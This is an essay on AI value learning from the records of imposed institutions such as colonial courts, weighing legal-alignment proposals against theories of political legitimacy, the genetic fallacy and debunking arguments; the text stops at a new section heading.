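# Learning Values from the Records of Institutions Whose Authority People Reject

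## How can an AI system learn values from institutional records?

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices, judgments or texts, so that an AI system can act on it. It is needed because nobody has produced a description of fairness or decency complete enough for a machine to follow. Researchers call an observed choice or decision used as evidence a demonstration. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian supplies one. So does a judge who awards damages for a broken contract, although it is harder to tell whether the award reflects the values of the judge, the legislature or society at large.

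Courts, legislatures and government offices have left many records that an AI system could use as demonstrations for learning values. An institutional record is a text or dataset that an institution produces when it exercises its power, such as a judgment, a statute, a police file or a land register. Many surviving records come from imposed institutions, which an outside or dominating power set up over a population without that population's agreement. Colonial courts and military occupations both left records of this kind. The affected population, the people over whom such an institution claimed authority, often rejected it. An AI system that learns values from these records may also learn something of what was wrong with the institution, and it is difficult to specify what that is.

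In an invented case, a colonial land court hears a dispute over pasture that a village has shared for generations. The magistrate finds that the land had no owner, grants it to a settler, and fines the villagers who keep grazing cattle there. The judgment, the receipt for the fine, and the new entry in the land register all survive.

### Routes from record to model

The broadest route is pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins law to AI design, lists case law, legislation, patents and legal treatises among the contents of pretraining datasets. Pretraining itself does not separate authoritative texts from mistaken ones, so the model learns to predict the land court's judgment in the same way as a novel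 ridiculing such judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) describes the resulting models as majoritarian. If most of the text about a group describes it unfavourably, the model will tend to do the same unless later training corrects it. But a majority of documents need not reflect the views of a majority of people, as in the invented case, where the court wrote a great deal and the villagers presumably wrote very little.

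After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. Much of this work aims at alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model to score answers, then use its scores to train the first model. Developers can use legal cases for part of this work. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that began with questions from an online legal advice forum and existing case studies. Legal experts discussed several possible AI responses to each and named the features that would change their minds, such as the user's location or the involvement of vulnerable people. A language model generated variations on the cases along those features,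 and members of the public judged how well an AI responded to them. When Caputo wrote, the team had built the method but had not yet trained a language model with it.

A developer could fill such a repository with decided cases, including old ones. The choice of features would then matter a good deal. Caputo objects that the project narrows the range of meanings from the start by letting experts pick the features. If the experts on land disputes list "registered title" and leave out "length of customary use", the villagers' long use of the land can't count in their favor when someone judges an answer.

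An AI system can also learn values from written principles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model ranks answers against a written list of principles, replacing many of the human comparisons. The company's 2023 list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, but Kolt and colleagues note that the later version of the constitution no longer incorporates such texts. OpenAI's equivalent document tells its models to comply with applicable law, which makes the statutes in force part of the models' instructions, regardless of who first enacted them.

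A model's interpretation of a principle also depends on its pretraining. Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity, and it performed well on tests of harmlessness. But they warned that the model's interpretation of the phrase would "necessarily be culture-bound" and would presumably be determined by the distribution of the pretraining data. A model trained on a short, benign constitution can therefore still be influenced by older texts that the drafters never looked at.

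Finally, a system can retrieve records while someone is using it. Kolt and colleagues suggest regularly updated databases of each jurisdiction's law for an AI system to consult before it acts. The system must first work out whose law applies. The candidates include the places where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, and where the affected people live. With retrieval, an auditor can see which document the system consulted, and an operator can remove it. A judgment absorbed in pretraining is much harder to trace, and changes at that stage can cost substantially more.

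### Knowing a rule, predicting a court, adopting a norm

A model can learn colonial law without adopting colonial values. It may know that a land ordinance says common grazing creates no rights. It may also predict how a magistrate would rule on the next dispute, which requires more than knowing the text, since magistrates do not always follow ordinances. A historian needs both abilities, and so does a lawyer trying to get the pasture back, but neither ability commits the model to the ordinance's values. The model adopts the rule when it treats the ordinance as a guide to conduct, for instance by advising a present-day land office that common grazing creates no rights.

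Kolt and colleagues make a similar distinction between legal capability and legal alignment. Most existing tests measure capability, often with bar exam questions. Far fewer measure alignment, such as whether an AI agent told to write an advertisement will refrain from fraud. For full adoption of the law, the survey uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term "internal point of view", which means accepting law as a standard for action rather than only avoiding penalties. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems might be designed to hold something like this view, because a system that only avoids penalties will look for loopholes.

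The survey adds that such acceptance could rest on recognising the legitimacy of legal institutions and procedures. People governed by an imposed court withhold this kind of acceptance. The villagers knew the rule and could predict the fine, but they did not take the rule as a reason to stop grazing. A system with the internal point of view towards the court's law would therefore accept the court's authority more fully than the villagers ever did.

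Prediction and adoption are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Suppose a user asks who owns the pasture, and the system answers with the ruling a court would give. The system is only predicting if it presents the ruling as the court's position, but if it states the ruling as the plain answer, it treats the court as the authority on who owns the pasture, even though no designer decided that it should.

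### Why alignment researchers turn to law

Developers mostly align their systems to documents written inside companies and to the preferences of paid annotators or users, with little public input. Law is an appealing alternative because it offers detailed rules tested in real disputes, established methods for settling conflicts between values, and procedures for changing those rules. Kolt and colleagues define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. They consider it necessary for safe and ethical AI but insufficient, since law does not address many of the things people care about.

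*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023), first circulated in 2022, had already made the bolder proposal of treating public law as a store of "democratically endorsed values" attached to pairs of situations and actions. A court judgment suits this format because it records the facts, what someone did, and a verdict on the conduct. Nay hopes to extract millions or even billions of such examples from legal text and use them to train decision-making AI agents. Statutes would convey what a society values in general, and case law would show how general directives apply to particular facts. Contracts and duties of loyalty would help a system learn what its user wants, while public law would define what it must not do to everyone else.

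Nay argues against using moral philosophy instead of law, largely because it lacks authority. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory precise enough to build with, or on how to test one, and society has no procedure for choosing a moral theory or revising it later, whereas courts and legislatures have such procedures for law. Surveys of moral opinion go out of date quickly, and nobody has authorised them to settle anything. Companies also fear liability, which gives them a reason to want law-abiding systems even where a more moral system would cost them sales.

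To explain why a statute would reveal what citizens value, Nay relies on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who reasons that elected legislators gain by matching public attitudes and risk their jobs by misjudging them. Legislation then works somewhat like an expert summary of opinion polls. This mechanism is plausible, if optimistic, but it depends entirely on elections. A colonial governor who answers to a ministry overseas has no such reason to track the opinions of villagers. The governor's ordinances may still be good evidence of the values of the ministry, or of the settlers who lobbied it.

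Caputo argues that judges and AI models face the same task, since a judge extrapolates from precedents to a new case and a model from training data to a new prompt. Legal theorists disagree about what a judge should do when precedents support several answers. Ronald Dworkin says the judge should keep the interpretations that fit existing decisions and choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo likens this to Constitutional AI, with pretraining supplying the fit and the written principles guiding the choice. Cass Sunstein doubts that people in a plural society will agree on high-level principles, so he has judges reason by analogy from case to case, which lets people accept an outcome for different reasons. Caputo likens this to the case repository.

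Principles and cases each partly make up for what the other lacks. A model given only a principle such as "be just" has to supply the meaning of justice itself, while a model given only cases isn't told which of their countless similarities matter. Caputo therefore proposes that people choose the principles, a model generate test cases for them, and the public's decisions on those cases determine what the principles mean.

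The comparison fails at a point that matters for imposed institutions. At the fitting stage, Dworkin's judge discards any interpretation that states no principle of justice, while pretraining has no such check. Caputo considers training a model to recognise racist material and rewrite the data before a new model learns from it, but doubts the idea because it may be better to correct the model afterwards "so that, knowing evil, the model could identify good". Sunstein's method has a related weakness. On Caputo's account, Sunstein blames *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, on a loose appeal to public welfare that closer attention to other precedents would have restrained. That remedy works only if the other precedents are decent, and in the land court it would just make the next eviction consistent with earlier ones.

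Both theories also assume that the law belongs to a community. Dworkin's judge consults the political morality of the judge's own community, and Sunstein's precedents gain standing as society accepts them. The magistrate and the villagers belonged to different political communities, and the villagers did not accept the ruling.

### The condition of legitimate lawmaking

Supporters of legal alignment acknowledge that it depends on the legitimacy of law. Kolt and colleagues say that its advantages derive "primarily from the public legitimacy of law", and they propose the content of rules from legitimate processes and institutions as a target for AI systems. They also want to borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation and legal structures such as agency law, under which an agent must sometimes ask the principal for clarification. Doubts about the source of rules matter most for their content,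 since a structure such as a duty to ask before acting may be useful whoever first wrote it down.

Legitimacy can be descriptive or normative. An institution has descriptive legitimacy if people accept its right to rule, and normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whether or not people accept it. The survey cites broad public support, which is descriptive, as well as accountability and open participation, which are reasons to think an institution deserves support. The villagers don't accept the hypothetical land court, and they had no procedure for shaping its law.

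Nay acknowledges in a footnote that the approach is "premised on law from democracy" and takes comfort in the spread of democracy around the world. That spread helps with laws made today but does little for older records, including those from colonies and occupations. The problem also affects the American law on which Nay concentrates, since enslaved people had no vote on the slave codes. Nay sees part of this problem and, without offering a method, calls for research on weighting legal data by how well it expresses people's values, taking into account historical injustice and whether marginalised groups' views appear in the data at all.

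Kolt and colleagues are firm that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They leave open the older dispute over whether anyone must obey an illegitimate authority. They do warn of the dangers of letting AI systems choose which laws to follow, and they mention international human rights as a possible standard. The larger gap is that their condition covers the law a designer selects as a target but not the text already in the pretraining data, where the land court's judgment is not marked as different from any other text.

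A model that learns from that judgment could inherit its illegitimacy in any of three senses, and each needs its own test. Inherited content means that the model adopts the substance of norms that served the imposed institution, such as the rule that common grazing creates no property. Inherited error means that the model learns false claims about what the affected population values because the record is wrong, for example if it infers from the court's findings that the villagers had no idea of ownership. Inherited lack of authority means that the learned norm has no authority over the villagers or their descendants, because the court that laid it down had none.

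## When does a population's rejection show that an institution is illegitimate?

Anyone who says that the land court's rule has no authority over the villagers assumes that the court had no right to govern them. The villagers believed it had no such right, but people have also rejected courts that treated them fairly and accepted courts that robbed them. Because rejection is an attitude, it directly shows only that an institution lacks descriptive legitimacy, or acceptance of its authority. It counts against normative legitimacy, the right to rule, only when combined with a theory of where that right comes from.

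### Belief in a right to rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when people have faith in it because it is old, because they trust its leaders or because they trust its legality. Weber wanted to explain social order, and thought such faith produced more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit could. On this definition, a population's rejection is enough to show that an institution is illegitimate. The villagers had no faith in the land court, so it had no legitimacy among them.

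In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) objects that definitions like Weber's turn a judgment about a state into a judgment about its subjects, and would let a state create its own right to rule by indoctrinating people. The political theorist David Beetham takes the middle position that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of its subjects' beliefs. A ruler who breaks the subjects' own rules of succession fails this test even if everyone obeys. But the test still has trouble with a regime that has had two generations to shape its subjects' beliefs.

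### What the main theories make of rejection

Simmons defends a consent theory derived from John Locke. In this theory, legitimacy is a right to impose binding duties on people, to have them comply, and to use force if they don't. A state gets this right over a person only through that person's free and informed consent. Simmons distinguishes legitimacy from justification. To justify a kind of state, one need only show that it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. An admirable state imposed from outside could be justified and still have no right to rule anyone.

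Under consent theory, the land court is therefore illegitimate, but the villagers' hostility has little to do with it, since a villager who never thought about the court hasn't consented either. Nearly every other court is illegitimate by the same standard, because hardly any state has the consent of most of its subjects. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, considers this a reason to abandon the theory, because politics is largely about how to get along when consent is missing. The theory also barely distinguishes a colonial court from an ordinary one, which is a drawback for anyone deciding which institutional records to trust.

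The legal philosopher Joseph Raz bases an authority's legitimacy on what it does for the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions in this theory. People must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. The matter must be one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. And the authority must base its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. A court that settled grazing disputes might meet these conditions if it studied the villagers' needs, but not if it weighed only the settlers' interests.

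None of these conditions is directly about whether people reject the authority, and Raz thinks consent matters only in marginal cases. But Kirby finds passages where Raz seems to add that subjects must reliably believe that the authority meets the conditions. If so, the villagers' disbelief would be enough to defeat the court's authority over them. Without this added condition, a court could bind people who have no way to tell whether it serves them. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose, because the belief condition fits his claim that people under authority still rely on their own judgment but conflicts with his view that governments may promote a true conception of the good, which some citizens will not share.

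Buchanan bases legitimacy on justice. A government is legitimate, meaning morally justified in wielding political power, if it credibly protects the basic human rights of everyone under it, respects those rights in doing so, and did not wrongly depose a legitimate government. Buchanan argues that everyone has a duty to help ensure that others have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, and that nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling such a basic duty. Refusing to consent to a government therefore does not by itself make it illegitimate. Buchanan also denies that legitimacy includes a right to be obeyed, and leaves open that a military occupation could be legitimate. But where democratic authorisation is possible, only a democratic government is legitimate.

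If legitimacy depends only on respect for rights, a population's rejection is at most a symptom of illegitimacy, since people often turn against a government because it abuses them. Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, objects that a colonial regime could in principle reform itself until it met this standard, as colonial reformers hoped it would. Buchanan's ban on deposing legitimate governments may not answer the objection, because many precolonial governments would also have failed the standard. The worry has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill considered despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it really improved them.

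Democratic theories explain more of what was wrong with colonial rule. On one common version, a government that denies some people a vote publicly treats them as inferiors. Most colonies fail this test, but not all. Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801, and France extended full citizenship and the vote to Algerians in the 1950s. Equal voting also does not determine which people should vote together. Stilz imagines France annexing Libya in 2011, giving every Libyan an equal vote, and winning a referendum on the merger because the French far outnumber the Libyans. The Libyans would have had no separate say in the merger.

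Stilz proposes that a state has the right to rule only if it protects basic rights and a wide majority of the people it rules actually affirm their political association. Affirmation matters partly because a state needs less repression when people cooperate willingly, and partly because people have an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own creation. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* similarly argues that citizens who affirm a state in effect license it to coerce them, even though affirming is different from consenting. Stilz's theory makes the best sense of the villagers' complaint because it treats their rejection as important in itself without requiring everyone to agree.

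### White resistance to school desegregation

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court ruled that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. Most white Southerners opposed the decision. In 1956, 101 members of Congress signed the Southern Manifesto, which called it a "clear abuse of judicial power". Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools from 1959 to 1964 to avoid integrating them. Resisters often described the ruling as something outsiders had forced on the South, and they would have had a strong case that the Court was illegitimate if a population's rejection were enough to make an institution so.

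Under Buchanan's theory, white parents' rejection of the ruling did not make the Court illegitimate, because the ruling protected the rights of Black children and the parents had no right to go on violating them. Raz's theory mostly supports the same conclusion, since a school board that obeyed would have acted on better reasons than its own. But if Raz's theory is read as requiring belief, the Court has no authority over a sincere segregationist, which is a serious objection to that reading.

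Under consent theory, a white Southerner who never consented to the authority of the United States had no duty to obey the Supreme Court simply because it had ruled, and neither did anyone else who never consented. But the duty not to shut Black children out of schools did not come from the Court, so lack of consent did not permit anyone to segregate.

Stilz does not discuss the case, but the theory can deal with it. Under the theory, a group that wants to leave a political association must be broadly inclusive and able to build institutions that protect the basic rights of all its members. Southern governments kept most Black adults from voting, and the resisters were defending the institutions that did the harm. Stilz also discounts the objections of people who refuse to take part in any feasible just state, because they are refusing a duty they owe to others. This reasoning can easily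 be extended to people who will accept a state only if it lets them dominate their neighbours.

Black Southerners were part of the South, and Black families in South Carolina and Virginia had brought two of the lawsuits that the Court decided in *Brown*, so it is also wrong to say that the South rejected the decision.

The villagers and the white Southern resisters both complained of outside interference. But the villagers had no voice in the court that took their land, whereas the resisters had votes, senators and judges, and objected to losing power over other people. A single population can have both kinds of complaint. If village custom kept widows off the pasture and the magistrate let them on, the men's anger about the widows would resemble the resisters' complaint, unlike their anger about the eviction.

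### Populations that accept domination

An institution can also be illegitimate without anyone rejecting it. Suppose the villagers' great-grandchildren learn at school that their ancestors owned nothing, and apply to the settler's family for grazing permits without objecting. The arrangement is legitimate under Weber's definition if they believe it is. Simmons would disagree, because people have often come to feel obligated to those whose power they could not resist. Stilz likewise gives no weight to affirmation that comes from fear or indoctrination. She counts it only where people have physical security, enough to live on, and the freedom to form and express dissenting opinions.

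*The legitimation trap* (Mergen and Özbilgin, 2026) describes how people who depend on an office for housing or land may come to accept an unjust arrangement by blaming their exclusion on their own lack of merit, patience or paperwork. The examples come from independent states that inherited colonial categories, such as South Africa, where families have waited for generations for the housing that the constitution promises. Mergen and Özbilgin treat self-blame as one of several responses, along with cynical compliance, withdrawal and open resistance, and deny that formerly colonised people share one psychology.

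Their caution matters because an observer who can dismiss any acceptance as indoctrination has made the population's opinion irrelevant. Stilz's conditions are useful because an observer can check them without first deciding what people ought to believe. If a critic of the court could publish, organise and keep a home, there is much less reason to dismiss the population's acceptance, even when it has grown under an institution that began in conquest.

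### Divided populations

Hawaii shows that whether a population seems to have accepted an institution can depend heavily on whose acceptance is counted. A group of American planters overthrew the monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Stilz treats the 1959 vote for statehood, with 93 per cent in favour, as a sign that the population had come to affirm American rule. But Native Hawaiians were by then a minority in the islands, and the ballot did not offer independence. The result shows that most voters preferred statehood to remaining a territory, but it is weaker evidence of what the descendants of the kingdom's subjects thought about American rule.

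A simple response would be to count everyone with something at stake. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz defines the principle behind this as the right of everyone affected by a decision to participate in the procedure governing it, and she sees problems with it. In the land dispute, it would give a say to the settler, whose farm depends on the ruling. If enough settlers lived in the district, a majority might even support the court.

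Simmons doesn't need a single count of the population, because he thinks a state can be legitimate over some of its subjects and not others, depending on its dealings with each. The land court might have authority over settlers who agreed to it and none over the villagers. This distinction is useful even to those who reject consent theory. The same magistrate can settle a dispute between two settlers and evict a village in the same week, and there is no reason to assume that the two judgments are equally legitimate.

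The villagers may also disagree among themselves. A headman paid by the governor has reasons to praise the court, and is more likely than a herder to leave letters praising it. Women may have reasons to use a court that the men resent. Richard Roberts, in *Litigants and Households* (2005), a history of colonial courts in the French Soudan, now Mali, found that wives seeking divorce made heavy use of the native tribunals that opened there in 1905. These wives did not necessarily approve of French rule, but a historian who reported that "the community" rejected the tribunals would be leaving them out, probably by relying on their husbands' accounts.

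Generations can also differ in whether they reject an institution. If grandparents cannot consent on behalf of their grandchildren, they probably cannot reject an institution on their behalf either. Stilz allows that a group that was oppressed in the past may reasonably remain alienated from a government that has since improved, much as a wife may reasonably leave a husband who has stopped drinking. But the group's living members must still feel that alienation, so a claim about rejection must specify the time as well as the group.

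### Why obedience is weak evidence

Stilz would measure affirmation by plebiscites, with high turnout and a consistent result over several votes. Few colonised populations ever got a plebiscite, so historians have to work from petitions, boycotts, riots and everyday obedience. Obedience is the most abundant of these and the least informative. As Buchanan points out, people may comply because they fear punishment, because their religion requires it, or because the law forbids something they already think is wrong. Staying in the territory is no better as evidence, since many people cannot afford to leave. To use obedience as evidence, a learner would have to separate people's values from their fear of sanctions, which is a separate mathematical problem.

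*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, used a survey to examine whether people obey because they feel obliged to or because they fear punishment. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and reached 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting, how likely they thought punishment was, and whether they felt an obligation to obey. People who felt more obligation reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for the fear of punishment, though their own moral views mattered more. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment improved their opinion of the authorities more than a favourable outcome did. Tyler called such treatment procedural justice, which includes a chance to state one's case, a neutral decision-maker and basic respect.

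Later researchers have questioned how much of this is cause and effect. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), argued that the evidence was mostly correlational, so existing trust in the police might explain both why people obey the law and why they describe their treatment as fair. Field experiments have not settled the matter. In Queensland, police used a script based on procedural justice at a randomly chosen half of sixty roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers who heard it came away with better opinions of the police. A Scottish trial of the same idea left drivers less satisfied.

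It is also unclear how widely the Chicago findings apply. Mergen and Özbilgin cite research on African survey data that connects willingness to obey with fair procedure and trustworthy government. But Justice Tankebe's 2009 survey study of Accra found that cooperation with the police depended mainly on whether people thought the police were effective, which he related to the colonial origins of policing in Ghana. In any case, Tyler's subject is descriptive legitimacy. A courteous magistrate who let the villagers speak might well have won more of them over, even though the pasture would still have gone to the settler.

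Even voluntary use of an imposed court is poor evidence that people endorsed it, because people may sue to get something from a court they think should not exist. Steve Stern, in *Peru's Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* (1982), describes how Andean communities in the region of Huamanga became persistent litigants in Spanish courts. They sought new counts of their populations, because a lower count meant that they owed fewer labourers to the mines and other colonial employers. Stern argues that their success also made them more dependent on Spanish power. Mergen and Özbilgin make a similar point about present-day offices that control land or welfare, where people may comply out of dependence, as a strategy or because they have no alternative.

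### Whose rejection, of what, and on what grounds

Rejection is useful evidence of illegitimacy when we know who rejected what, and why. Establishing who rejected it means identifying a particular group at a particular time and giving some account of members who disagreed or left no record. A finding based only on evidence from headmen should be limited to headmen.

People may reject an institution, a rule or a single ruling. Irish republicans set up their own courts in 1920, and in much of the country people took their disputes there and deserted the British courts. Yet the new courts largely kept applying the existing law, apart from provisions they considered hostile to Ireland. A learner that treated the boycott as a rejection of English contract law would have got Irish values wrong. White Southerners, by contrast, attacked one line of rulings while relying on federal law for much else.

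People's reasons for rejecting an institution determine how much their rejection counts against its right to rule. It counts for a lot when they object that the institution violates their basic rights or that outsiders govern them without their agreement, but for little when they object that it protects somebody else from them. Many real objections mix these reasons, which then have to be judged separately, as with the villagers' anger about the widows and the eviction.

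The villagers' refusal to stop grazing meets all three conditions if the women and the poorer herders shared it. The villagers rejected both the court and its rule about common land because outsiders had used them to take what the villagers lived on. A villager who complained only that the fine was too high would have been rejecting one ruling, which would not be evidence against the court's right to judge cases.

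## Can a norm inherit the illegitimacy of its source?

Suppose the district with the disputed pasture now belongs to an independent state, and its land office uses a model trained partly on the old court's judgments. A herder asks whether her family has any claim to the pasture, and the model answers that common grazing creates no property. Someone might call this answer illegitimate because the court that first gave it was illegitimate. The full argument is as follows.

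1. The land court had no right to rule the villagers.
2. So its rule that common grazing creates no property had no authority over them.
3. The model learned the rule from the court's records.
4. A norm learned from an illegitimate source is itself illegitimate.
5. So the model's norm is illegitimate.

The word "illegitimate" changes meaning in the course of the argument. An institution is illegitimate if it lacks the right to rule, but a norm doesn't rule anyone. The conclusion could mean that the norm is bad (inherited content), that it rests on a false belief about the villagers (inherited error), or that it has no claim to bind them (inherited lack of authority). Whether each step is sound depends on which of these is meant.

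### Testing the steps

Only the reading about authority depends on the institution having no right to rule. An elected parliament could also take away herders' pasture, and the law would be just as bad for them. An occupying army may count households accurately to tax them, while a court that everyone accepts may misunderstand a minority's customs. For the readings about content and error, an institution's lack of a right to rule is at most a reason to check its records closely.

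The second step is sound if it means that the court's say-so gave the villagers no duty to comply. Like the white Southerners who rejected *Brown*, they could still have had duties that did not come from the court, such as not poisoning wells. This step does not show that a rule is bad or that a finding is false.

The third step is a causal claim and may be hard to establish. The training data probably also includes the same rule in textbooks, memoirs and later statutes, so the model might give the same answer if its developer had removed every judgment from that data. Inheriting content also requires the model to adopt the rule as a guide to conduct, but the model can inherit errors without adopting the rule. For example, a model that condemns the eviction may still repeat the court's finding that the villagers had no idea of ownership. If the present legislature has re-enacted the rule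 and the model relies on that statute, the rule's authority depends on the legislature, and the court's defects no longer determine whether the rule has authority.

That leaves the fourth step, which is false as a general principle.

### The genetic fallacy

The land court presumably punished theft as well. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, argued that as long as people can hurt one another and need to grow and keep food, a legal system without rules against violence and theft would have no point. Even a very bad court will therefore enforce some good rules. A model that learned from its judgments that stealing is wrong has not learned a bad norm, and rejecting the norm because of the court would be the genetic fallacy.

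Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* describes the genetic fallacy as supposing that a belief's origin generally settles whether it is true. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) gives the example of a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the theory is right, refuting Marx requires finding a flaw in the reasons he gave.

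Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. In the same decade, Hans Reichenbach insisted that where a theory came from and whether anyone has good grounds for it are separate questions. According to Srinivasan, he seems to have been answering the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. Persecutors, too, have dismissed ideas because of their source, so any scheme that discounts records by origin calls for care.

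The objection defeats the fourth step as far as content goes. But the theft example is more complicated than it looks, because nobody can apply a ban on theft without deciding who owns what. The land court treated a villager who took a settler's calf as a thief, but a settler who took the village's pasture as its owner. Hart himself observed that a legal system could meet the minimum and still deny a slave population any protection from violence and theft. A model that learns the norm from decided cases also learns how the court applied it, and those applications may still reflect the court's purposes. A test for inherited content would have to vary who takes what from whom, because asking the model whether theft is wrong would reveal very little.

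### Debunking the record

Origins can still count against a belief without proving it false. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on a rationality forum, suggests that a belief's reliability depends on its causes. For example, people trust a chess computer's move because they understand how the program searches, even if they can't check the move themselves. Anyone can judge a norm against theft on its merits, but a learner can't check what the villagers believed about their pasture a century ago and has to rely on whoever wrote it down.

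People who make debunking arguments challenge that reliance by trying to show that a belief came from what Kahane calls an off-track process, one that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Srinivasan calls this alethic indifference. Her oldest example comes from the Greek thinker Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and cattle. The gods might look human, but the Greeks' belief is not evidence that they do if the Greeks would have pictured them that way regardless.

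The land court's finding that the pasture had no owner is open to this argument. It is evidence about the villagers only to the extent that the magistrate would have written something else had they believed something else. In terms of odds:

odds after reading the record = odds before × (chance of this record if the villagers believed they owned the pasture ÷ chance of this record if they did not)

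Suppose, using invented figures, that a historian starts out 80 per cent confident that the villagers regarded the pasture as common property, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the magistrate was under orders to find land for settlers and would have written "no owner" 95 per cent of the time whatever the villagers thought, the fraction equals one and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A less compliant magistrate might have written it 60 per cent of the time where villagers believed they owned the land and 90 per cent where they did not. The finding would then lower the odds to about 2.7 to 1, or 73 per cent. A ruling for the village by the same magistrate would have raised the odds to 16 to 1, because it went against the court's usual leaning. A biased record can therefore still be useful, and the bias can make some entries more informative.

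Klement makes a similar point from logic in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*. People often infer that a belief is likely to be true because its truth best explains why anyone holds it, but a better explanation can undermine that inference. If the demand for settler farms explains the finding better than an inquiry into village custom does, the finding loses its support.

A debunking argument needs accurate history. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2021) discusses Freud's story that belief in God grew out of repressed guilt over a prehistoric crime. The story would undermine religious belief if it were true, but few scientists take it seriously. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities often propose a surprising hypothesis about where a view came from and then treat it as established. Likewise, pointing out that the court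 was colonial only begins a debunking argument. One still has to show that the magistrate had such orders, or that the findings followed the settlers' demand for land.

Srinivasan doubts that debunking works even then. The critic has to describe the method that produced the belief, and the two sides will describe it differently. A defender of the land court would say that the magistrate heard witnesses and inspected the ground, and the critic would reply that the real method was to find land for settlers. Srinivasan thinks no one can choose between such descriptions without relying on the beliefs in dispute. The critic's own standards of good method also come from a particular upbringing, so the argument may undermine itself.

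This is a serious problem when the dispute is about whether long use *ought* to create property, because the critic also learned about property from some legal system. It is less serious when the dispute is about what the villagers believed. Petitions, songs, boundary stones and the memories of neighbouring villages can show whether the court's findings varied with the facts, and none of that evidence depends on the critic's politics. Debunking is therefore best suited to detecting inherited error. It can also remove a court's support for a moral norm, but a norm with other support, such as the ban on theft, will survive. It has no direct bearing on authority, because a perfectly accurate court may still have no right to rule.

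### Authority that depends on the source

Who issued a rule doesn't make it good or bad, but can determine whether it binds anyone. Hart described commands as meant to give "content-independent" reasons. Adams, in *In Defense of Content-Independence*, calls a reason content-independent when neither its existence nor its weight varies with the content of the command. In Adams's example, a parent tells a child to go to bed. If the parent says "eat your peas" instead, the child still has a duty to obey, though the duty is now to eat the peas. But if a stranger tells the child to go to bed, the child has no duty to obey, even though the content hasn't changed.

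Joseph Raz adds that authoritative directives are meant to be pre-emptive, so that subjects set aside their own view of the merits and comply (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Obligation and Authority*, 2003). Some philosophers deny that law ever gives people reasons of this kind to comply. Others disagree. Flanigan argues in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* that people do have reasons to obey the law because it is the law, and that these sometimes amount to an obligation.

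If some courts do have authority, the land court was in the position of Adams's stranger. Its order did not give the villagers a duty to stop grazing their cattle. It did give them a reason to move the cattle at night, just as a stranger's command can give the child a reason to tell a parent.

It is slightly misleading to say that the model inherits this lack of authority, because models don't inherit authority either. Even a model trained only on the judgments of an admirable court would have no right to command anyone. But when that model reports one of the court's rules, the user can trace the rule to an institution that binds them. The herder can trace the answer about grazing only to the land court, which lacks that authority.

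Much therefore depends on how the model uses the rule. In *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, Noam Gur distinguishes statements that describe reasons as a practice like law assumes them to be from statements that evaluate whether those reasons are real. "Under the 1904 ordinance, common grazing creates no property" is a statement of the first kind. A model that answers this way is like an expert, and the Encyclopedia points out that experts, unlike political authorities, do not claim to be owed obedience.

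The claim to obedience can return when someone acts on the model's output. If a clerk reads the model's answer and refuses the herder's application, the herder must comply with the state's decision whether or not she thinks it right. The state may have legitimate authority in general, but if no present lawmaker chose the grazing rule, the clerk has used that authority to enforce a rule that has none of its own. The same can happen without a clerk if the office lets an AI agent process registrations and the agent rejects every form that names a village as owner because owners in the old register were always individuals. The agent hasn't claimed a right to rule, and perhaps couldn't, but the herder is in the same position as if the magistrate had rejected the form.

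### The informer and her husband's judges

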